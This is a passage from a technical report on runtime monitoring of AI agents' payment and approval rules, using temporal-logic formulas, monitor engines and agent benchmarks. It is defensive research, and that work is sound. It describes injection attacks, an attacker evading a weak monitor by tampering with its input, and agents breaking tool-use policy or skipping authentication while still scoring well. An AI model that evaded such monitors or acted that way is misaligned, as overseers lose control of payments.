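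One mistake in the study shows how a false witness can hide violations. The keyword list for approvals originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matches the end of "slack". The program therefore treated 595 calls to tools such as invite_user_to_slack as approvals, and each one stopped every rule from reporting violations for the rest of its run. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 percent. Such an error can be harder to notice than wrongly classifying an event as a risky action, which causes a false alarm.

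### Known payees

A more specific rule flags a bank transfer only if its payee hasn't appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. Its violation form is

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p)

Kekatos and colleagues write □∀p in front of this formula. Read literally, that requires a violation for every payee at every moment, so □∀p should instead go in front of the rule, transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p). They tested a similar rule for email recipients in AgentDojo's workspace tasks.

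| Tasks | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | any financial action without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace | any export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule removed almost half of the false alarms and lost about a ninth of the detections. There were only 25 ordinary runs for banking and 46 for the workspace, so Kekatos and colleagues also pooled runs from many models. Of 700 ordinary banking runs, the payee rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged. The payee rule flags only a subset of what the general rule flags, so it could not have added alarms, and the size of the reduction is more informative than its direction.

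The payee rule also binds a single variable, p, whose value comes from the transfer. A monitor doesn't need to identify which account record mentioned the payee, so slicing on p is enough.

### A payee from a genuine lookup

The payee rule is only as reliable as the data it treats as account records. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter version that trusts a payee only if it came back from a lookup that the agent itself made. They define a known payee by

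known(p) ↔ ●(lookup(t) ∧ ○result(t,p))

Here t identifies a lookup. The operators ● ("previous") and ○ ("next") cancel out for the result, so known(p) holds when a result containing p arrives immediately after its lookup.

The printed formula has no quantifier for t. The natural reading is ∃t, "some lookup returned p", because "for all t" would require every possible lookup to have returned the same payee. On this reading, a breach is

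transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆∃t (result(t,p) ∧ ●lookup(t))

and t is a joining variable, since the result must answer the same lookup that the agent made.

In the trace lookup(1), result(1,acme), result(2,zed), transfer(zed), the agent never made lookup 2, so Zed isn't a trusted payee and a correct monitor reports the transfer. Plain slicing on p also reports it, but only because the slice for Zed omits lookup(1) and result(2,zed), which both carry a value for t, and leaves just the transfer. It would report a legitimate transfer to Acme for the same reason.

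Removing t from the events doesn't help. The slice for Zed is then lookup, result, transfer, which looks like a lookup followed by its answer. Slicing has removed Acme's result from between those two events, so they satisfy even the requirement to be adjacent, and the monitor misses the violation.

Quantified event automata can check the rule with the prefix ∀p∃t. Payees recur, but the witness doesn't expire, because a payee stays known once a lookup has returned it. MonPoly can match each result with its lookup when the result arrives, and then store only the payee. Alternatively, the software that runs the tools could do the matching and log returned(p) only for genuine results. The rule would then need no "there exists", but the monitor would depend on that software being correct.

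The requirement that the result come immediately after the lookup can cause false alarms. If an agent makes two lookups at once, the log may read lookup(1), lookup(2), result(1,acme), result(2,bolt), and the event just before Acme's result belongs to the other lookup. Agents do this often, even when their instructions forbid it. Palumbo and colleagues found several tool calls in 34.5 percent of the tool-calling turns in their unguarded airline runs, although the policy allows only one at a time. A better formula requires only that the lookup still be waiting for an answer:

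∃t (result(t,p) ∧ ●(¬answered(t) S lookup(t)))

where answered(t) means that a result for t arrives. If a lookup returns several payees, the log has to put them at the same time point.

Kekatos and colleagues then tested both checks against an attacker who tampers with the monitor's input data. The attacker evaded the weaker check on 94 to 99 percent of the runs that check had flagged, but never evaded the lookup-bound check. They note that this result covers only the attacks they tried. They list a Python script for the experiment, so the missing quantifier in the printed formula probably didn't affect the numbers.

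On the original recordings, the two checks each flagged 403 of 576 successful banking attacks and 6 of 25 ordinary runs. In a test without an attacker, t would therefore have seemed unnecessary.

### How often recordings contain approvals

Kekatos and colleagues counted the approvals in existing recordings to find out whether those recordings can test approval rules at all. They found none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 in 483 STAC chains and 2 in 571 R-Judge records. AgentDojo runs can't contain any because the user sends only one message, at the start, and can't respond to a proposal. STAC has more conversation, and a search of the users' messages found permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

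They then examined 1,980 recorded conversations from *τ-bench*, in which customers send about seven messages on average. In 1,039 of them (52.5 percent), the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records approvals, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would miss all of these permissions.

The agent made a change in 88.7 percent of the conversations, and about 59 percent of those contain a recognized permission. The policy requires permission for every change, so in the others either the agent broke the policy or the search missed the customer's wording, and the count doesn't show which.

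A trace with no approvals is a poor test for comparing monitors, because every payment in it violates the payment rule. JavaMOP's default mode, which wrongly reports every payment when approvals name a person, would get a perfect score on it, and so would a monitor that ignores the second half of the rule. The errors described earlier appear only when some payments have a valid witness.

Even *τ-bench* covers only part of the problem. Each conversation has one customer, so a monitor never has to choose between possible approvers or check that the approver and the role holder are the same person. The conversations could test whether a "yes" matches the right proposal. But *τ-bench* has no labels for attacks, and the scoring in its successor can't replace them, because it mainly checks the final database state. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 unguarded retail runs in which the agent accessed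 product data before authenticating the customer, and 13 of them still received full marks.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the actor, the recipient, a timestamp and an approval identifier. They add that the fields will stay empty unless users get a turn to approve something. To test time limits and other conditions that the recordings lack, they generated 1,400 artificial traces. MonPoly classified all of them correctly, but none of the seven rules in that set has a joining witness.

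A company can write such tests itself, as pairs of traces that differ only in the connection it wants to check. For the full payment rule, the monitor should accept `grant(ana), approve(ana,7), pay(7)` and reject `grant(ben), approve(ana,7), pay(7)`. To test whether the monitor wrongly rejects valid payments, the company can add `grant(ben)` to the start of the first trace. The monitor should still accept the payment, although Ben never approved it.

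## How a rule can be checked correctly and still permit the wrong payment

A monitor can evaluate a formula correctly and still let a wrong payment through, because the formula may be weaker than the company's policy. Empty domains and misplaced quantifiers, both covered earlier, are two causes. Four more concern the witness, which is the approval that satisfies the "there exists" part of the rule. The same approval may count for several payments, it may match the payment too loosely, someone may have withdrawn it, or its parts may come from different people. Every correct monitor accepts the bad trace in these cases, so only changing the rule helps.

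### One approval for several payments

Suppose again that payments have no numbers, so the events approve(m,v) and pay(v) name only the payee v. The rule is

□∀v (pay(v) → ∃m ◆approve(m,v))

The trace approve(ana,acme), pay(acme), pay(acme) satisfies the rule because both payments have the same earlier approval. If Ana meant to approve only one payment, the second is a breach, but "there exists" doesn't require a different approval for each payment. Payment numbers solve this only when combined with the earlier rule against making the same payment twice.

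*A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (Aiba, Waga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six rules for systems in which every request needs a later response. People tend to write these rules as one. A waiter can answer every call from a table with a single visit, but a vending machine must dispense one item for each coin. The usual formula for "every request gets a response" fits only the waiter's case.

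The payment rule is the mirror image, because a payment needs an earlier approval. Reading the trace backwards turns payments into requests and approvals into responses. The paper's three questions then become:

1. May the agent make two payments in a row, with no approval in between?
2. If so, does one approval cover them all?
3. May there be spare approvals?

The answers give six types, here with their verdicts on three short traces for one payee:

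| Type | Payments in a row | One approval covers all | Spare approvals | approve, pay, pay | approve, approve, pay | approve, approve, pay, pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR1 | yes | yes | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| RR2 | yes | yes | no | accept | reject | reject |
| RR3 | yes | no | yes | reject | accept | accept |
| RR4 | yes | no | no | reject | reject | accept |
| RR5 | no | – | yes | reject | accept | reject |
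| RR6 | no | – | no | reject | reject | reject |

Each row has a different set of three verdicts, so a company can find its type by deciding which of these traces it would accept. The formula above is RR1, the most permissive type. The earlier rule that each payment needs a fresh approval is RR5. A company whose approvals each cover one payment probably wants RR3, where every payment uses up an approval and unused approvals are allowed.

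The mistake is easy to make. Aiba and colleagues discuss a textbook formula meant to forbid responses that nobody requested, a rule much like RR2. The formula only forbids responses before the first request, so it accepts the sequence request, response, response. MENTOR's formula ¬pay(p) W approved(p) has the same gap, because it stops constraining payments once the first approval arrives.

### Matching by counting

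RR3 requires that each payment can be matched with a different earlier approval. Aiba and colleagues prove that such a matching exists exactly when a counting condition holds. Reversed in time, the condition is that no initial part of the trace contains more payments than approvals.

If each payment has its own earlier approval, no initial part of the trace contains more payments than approvals, because any part that contains a payment also contains its approval. Conversely, suppose no initial part contains more payments than approvals. We can then match each payment to its own earlier approval by going through the trace in order, adding each approval to a pile and removing one for each payment. The pile is never empty when a payment arrives, because that payment would then make the payments outnumber the approvals.

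Here is a trace with two approvals and three payments:

| Event | Approvals so far | Payments so far | Unused approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(ana,acme) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| pay(acme) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| approve(ben,acme) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| pay(acme) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| pay(acme) | 2 | 3 | none left: breach |

The RR1 formula accepts all three payments. Comparing the total numbers of approvals and payments at the end wouldn't be enough either, because the sequence "approve, pay, pay, approve" has two of each and its second payment is still a breach.

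Counting approvals and payments works only if any earlier approval can cover any later payment. Suppose one approval allows up to 100 and another up to 1,000, and the agent then makes two payments of 500. The counts match, but both payments need the larger approval.

A finite automaton that reads only "approve" and "pay" can't check RR3. Suppose a deterministic one with k states could. There are k + 1 traces consisting of 0 to k approvals, so two of them, with i and j approvals and i < j, must end in the same state. The automaton must accept j payments after j approvals, so it also accepts j payments after only i approvals, which is wrong. Nondeterministic automata can't check RR3 either, since each has a deterministic equivalent. Finite automata can check any rule that temporal logic without data can express, so that logic can't express RR3.

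Adding a counter to the automaton is enough. A quantified event automaton can store the number of unused approvals in a free variable, as the auction automaton stored the highest bid. A company could also allow at most ten unused approvals at a time, which a finite automaton can count. Another option is RR5, which never lets payments outnumber approvals but raises a false alarm when two approvals precede two payments.

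Some temporal monitors can count as well. MonPoly has operators for sums and averages, and *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* adds them to VeriMon. But these monitors' tables hold each row only once. If Ana approves two payments to Acme, the table for ◆approve(m,v) has only one row for Ana and Acme, so a simple count gives one approval and the second payment causes a false alarm. To avoid this, the log has to distinguish the two approvals.

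### Approvals that the agent can spend once

A unique identifier for each approval does this and removes the need to count. Let approve(a,m,v) carry the identifier a, and let the agent cite it in pay(a,v). Two first-order rules are then enough:

- □∀a∀v (pay(a,v) → ∃m ◆approve(a,m,v))
- □∀a∀v (pay(a,v) → ¬●◆∃w pay(a,w))

The first rule requires the cited approval to exist and to name the payee. The second forbids a payment from citing an approval that an earlier payment has already cited. In the trace above, the third payment must cite either a used approval or one that doesn't exist, and both break a rule. A third rule has to check that no two approvals share an identifier.

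Security protocol designers call this problem replay, where somebody sends a valid message twice. Tamarin Prover is a tool that proves properties of every possible run of a protocol, and the *Property Specification* part of its manual distinguishes two kinds of agreement. In payment terms, non-injective agreement requires every payment to have an approval with the same data t. Injective agreement also requires that no other payment use the same t. The manual adds that t must contain a fresh value. Otherwise, two separately approved payments of 100 to Acme would have the same t, and the injective formula would reject both.

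Rule writers need to be careful when moving these formulas into a monitor. The Tamarin manual's formula for non-injective agreement doesn't require the approval to come before the payment. This is harmless in a proof about all runs, because the proof also covers the run that stops right after the payment, and that run must already contain the approval. But a monitor that reads one finished log would accept an approval given after the payment. Tamarin also lets users assume that a value is unique, which excludes every trace with a duplicate from the proof. A real log may contain duplicates, so a monitor has to check for them.

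A guard that blocks payments has to look up the identifier and mark it as spent in one indivisible step. Otherwise two simultaneous attempts could both pass the check. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, built such a guard for AP2. At the time, AP2's specification didn't require verifiers to accept a mandate only once. The guard deletes each identifier after its mandate expires, so its memory use doesn't grow with the whole payment history. At 10,000 transactions per second, a check took about 3.8 milliseconds.

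Reuse can happen without an attacker. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* found an example in a draft session scheme for MPP, a protocol for payments over the web. The server records a charge but its reply gets lost, so the agent retries and the server records the charge again. The proposed fix stores each request's identifier with its result, so a retry returns the old result.

Payment law has a similar single-use rule. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets standards for customer authentication, allows a payment provider to accept an authentication code only once.

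### An approval that doesn't fix the amount

Spending each approval once doesn't help if the approval covers too much. Let approve(m,v,y) mean that m approves a payment of y to v, and let pay(v,x) be a payment of x to v. A rule writer who thinks only about payees might write

□∀v∀x (pay(v,x) → ∃m∃y ◆approve(m,v,y))

The trace approve(ana,acme,100), pay(acme,9000) satisfies this rule because the approved amount y can be anything, but the company would want the payment reported as a violation. Requiring the approval to match the payment's own amount, ∃m ◆approve(m,v,x), fixes this. If the approval sets an upper limit instead, the condition is x ≤ y, but two payments of 60 would then both pass under a single limit of 100. To prevent that, the company must also restrict each approval to one payment or compare the limit with the sum of the payments.

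*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* writes many of its properties in one form: for every effect with context γ, there exists an earlier requirement with the same γ. The context can include the parties, the terms, the session and the credential. After the approval, the agent can change anything that γ leaves out. A rule writer can find such gaps by listing the payment's arguments and looking for a matching argument in the approval for each one. The STAC rules described earlier leave large gaps because they match only the chain number.

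The EU regulation requires a payment's authentication code to be specific to the amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code only has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. If a payer approves a batch of 1,000 for Acme and Bolt, expecting each to get 500, the code would also be valid for payments of 900 and 100, because the total and the payees are the same. A company that cares about the split has to record each payee's amount in its approval events.

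An argument can also be present but match too easily. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* found that the verifier in AP2's Python software compares merchant identifiers only if neither is empty. Otherwise it compares the merchant's name and website, so a different merchant with the same name and website passes. The software can also compare a payment mandate with the final checkout, but it skips this check if the calling program doesn't supply the expected value.

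Single-use checks and matching checks stop different attacks. In simulations by Lan and colleagues, a matching check stopped mandates that an attacker had redirected to another merchant or task, and a single-use check stopped mandates that had already been used. A baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped neither attack. The minimal context they match is the task, the agent, the merchant and the scope of the action, so a company would have to make sure the amount is included too.

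### An approval that somebody withdrew

Let withdraw(m,p) mean that m takes back an approval of payment p. The trace approve(ana,7), withdraw(ana,7), pay(7) satisfies the short payment rule because ◆ never becomes false again. The repair replaces "once" with "since":

□∀p (pay(p) → ∃m (¬withdraw(m,p) S approve(m,p)))

Adding ¬◆withdraw(m,p) to the old rule would also reject this trace, but then any new approval by Ana after a withdrawal would not count. The supplier policy in Maris has the same effect because it never restores consent.

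The new rule makes m a joining variable even though it does not check the approver's right to approve. In the trace approve(ana,7), approve(ben,7), withdraw(ana,7), pay(7), Ben's approval still stands, so the rule accepts the payment. Without the names, a monitor would receive two approvals followed by a withdrawal and report a breach. If the company wants any withdrawal to stop the payment, the rule needs ¬∃n withdraw(n,p) on the left of S.

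The full payment rule also accepts an approval by somebody who loses the right to approve before the agent pays. To make the loss cancel the approval, let valid(m,p) stand for approve(m,p) ∧ (¬revoke(m) S grant(m)) and require

∃m ((¬withdraw(m,p) S valid(m,p)) ∧ (¬revoke(m) S valid(m,p)))

The two halves may start from different approvals by the same person, but this does no harm because, if both hold, there has been neither a withdrawal nor a revocation since the later approval.

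This depends on the withdrawal reaching the log in time. *ActWithin* describes a payer who approves four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, an alternative recipient for each, and at most one change of recipient. The payer then decides to change the recipient of the 12 units, but the payouts fall due before the payment system can verify this decision. A compromised agent instead uses the one permitted change on a 4-unit payout. The 12 units go to the old recipient and the 4 units to a replacement the payer didn't want, so 16 of the 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

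Each of those payments has a valid approval. No formula over the trace can reject them without also rejecting correct payments, because the same trace would be correct if the payer had decided to change the smaller payout. *ActWithin* proves that, under these conditions, no guard that lets every approved plan finish on time can reduce the worst-case loss below 16 units. Limiting the agent to one replacement achieves this minimum, while a 12-unit cap on replacements allows a loss of 24. If deadlines permit, holding the payments until the decision is in the log is a better repair.

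### Parts of a witness from different sources

"Somebody with the right to approve has approved the payment" contains two conditions, and a rule writer may give each its own quantifier:

(∃m ◆approve(m,p)) ∧ (∃m (¬revoke(m) S grant(m)))

Using the letter m twice doesn't connect them, because each quantifier reaches only to the end of its own brackets. One person can satisfy the first half and another the second. The same mistake can occur with moments and with approvals:

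| Condition for the payment | Trace that it wrongly accepts | What it mixes |
|---|---|---|
| (∃m ◆approve(m,p)) ∧ (∃m (¬revoke(m) S grant(m))) | grant(ben), approve(ana,7), pay(7) | two people |
| ∃m (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ◆grant(m)) | grant(ana), revoke(ana), approve(ana,7), pay(7) | two moments |
| ∃m (∃y ◆approve(m,v,y) ∧ ∃w ◆approve(m,w,x)) | approve(ana,acme,100), approve(ana,bolt,9000), pay(acme,9000) | two approvals |

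In the second row, one person satisfies both parts, but at different times. The operator ◆ means "there exists" over positions, so two uses of ◆ can be satisfied at two different positions. In the third row, the person is also the same, but the payee comes from one approval and the amount from another.

If a rule splits its conditions across separate quantifiers, ◆ operators or events, the fix is to combine them under a single quantifier, ◆ or event, respectively. This gives the full payment rule for the first two rows and ∃m ◆approve(m,v,x) for the third.

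Refactoring can introduce this error into Datalog rules. If one rule derives PayeeApproved and another derives AmountApproved, a third rule that requires both can be satisfied by two different approvals. Passing the approval's identifier through all three rules ensures that both facts come from the same approval. The protocol models in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* use a transaction identifier in the same way, so that the confirmation of one transaction can't justify a delivery for another.

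### A pair of traces for each quantifier

A company can test for all four errors with pairs of traces like those in the previous section, writing at least one pair for each quantifier. The pairs below are for a rule that combines the repairs, with approval identifiers and amounts:

□∀a∀v∀x (pay(a,v,x) → ∃m (¬withdraw(a) S (approve(a,m,v,x) ∧ (¬revoke(m) S grant(m)))))

The rule that the agent may spend each approval only once also applies. Unless the table shows a different start, every trace begins with `grant(ana)`, `approve(1,ana,acme,100)`, `approve(2,ana,acme,100)`, `approve(3,ana,bolt,900)`.

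| What the pair tests | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single use | pay(1,acme,100), pay(2,acme,100) | pay(1,acme,100), pay(1,acme,100) |
| Amount | pay(1,acme,100) | pay(1,acme,900) |
| Payee and amount from one approval | pay(3,bolt,900) | pay(3,acme,900) |
| Withdrawal | withdraw(2), pay(1,acme,100) | withdraw(1), pay(1,acme,100) |
| Same person | pay(1,acme,100) | the same, with grant(ben) instead of grant(ana) |
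| Right held at the approval | revoke(ana), pay(1,acme,100) | the same, with revoke(ana) moved to just before the approvals |

To test a "for all" quantifier, the company can put a good and a bad payment in the same trace and check that the monitor reports only the bad one.

The traces that should pass are included to catch a rule that rejects everything. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* guards against the same problem by using 269 of its 529 lemmas to show that some particular run is possible. In one case, a server delivers a purchase while the blockchain can still cancel the payment. The repaired model changes only that step, and Tamarin then proves that early delivery is impossible and that delivery after confirmation can still happen.

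It also helps to undo each repair in turn and rerun the tests. Without the repair, the matching "should fail" trace should pass. If it still fails, another part of the rule is rejecting it, and the pair doesn't test the repair.

The last step is to run every trace on two independent engines, as in the random tests that found errors in MonPoly. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues also included DejaVu in such tests. For a company's rule, MonPoly and DejaVu make a better pair than MonPoly and VeriMon, because MonPoly and VeriMon share the code that reads formulas and logs.

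Engines can disagree without either having a bug. DejaVu allows only one event per position, so "approve and pay at the same position" is always false there but can be true in MonPoly. When Schneider and colleagues tested DejaVu, they avoided such formulas, as well as formulas with time limits, future operators or free variables. The combined rule above meets these restrictions if each event is on its own line in the log.

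If the engines agree, they are less likely to have evaluated the formula incorrectly on those traces. But their agreement is not evidence that the formula expresses the policy. Any two correct engines will accept the trace approve(ana,acme), pay(acme), pay(acme) under the first rule in this section. Agreement also can't reveal an error in the events that both engines receive. Four monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains, but all four read events from which a converter had already removed each call's arguments.

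The people responsible for the policy therefore have to decide the expected verdicts before anyone runs a monitor. If a company copies the verdicts from a monitor's output, the tests will pass even if the formula misstates the policy.
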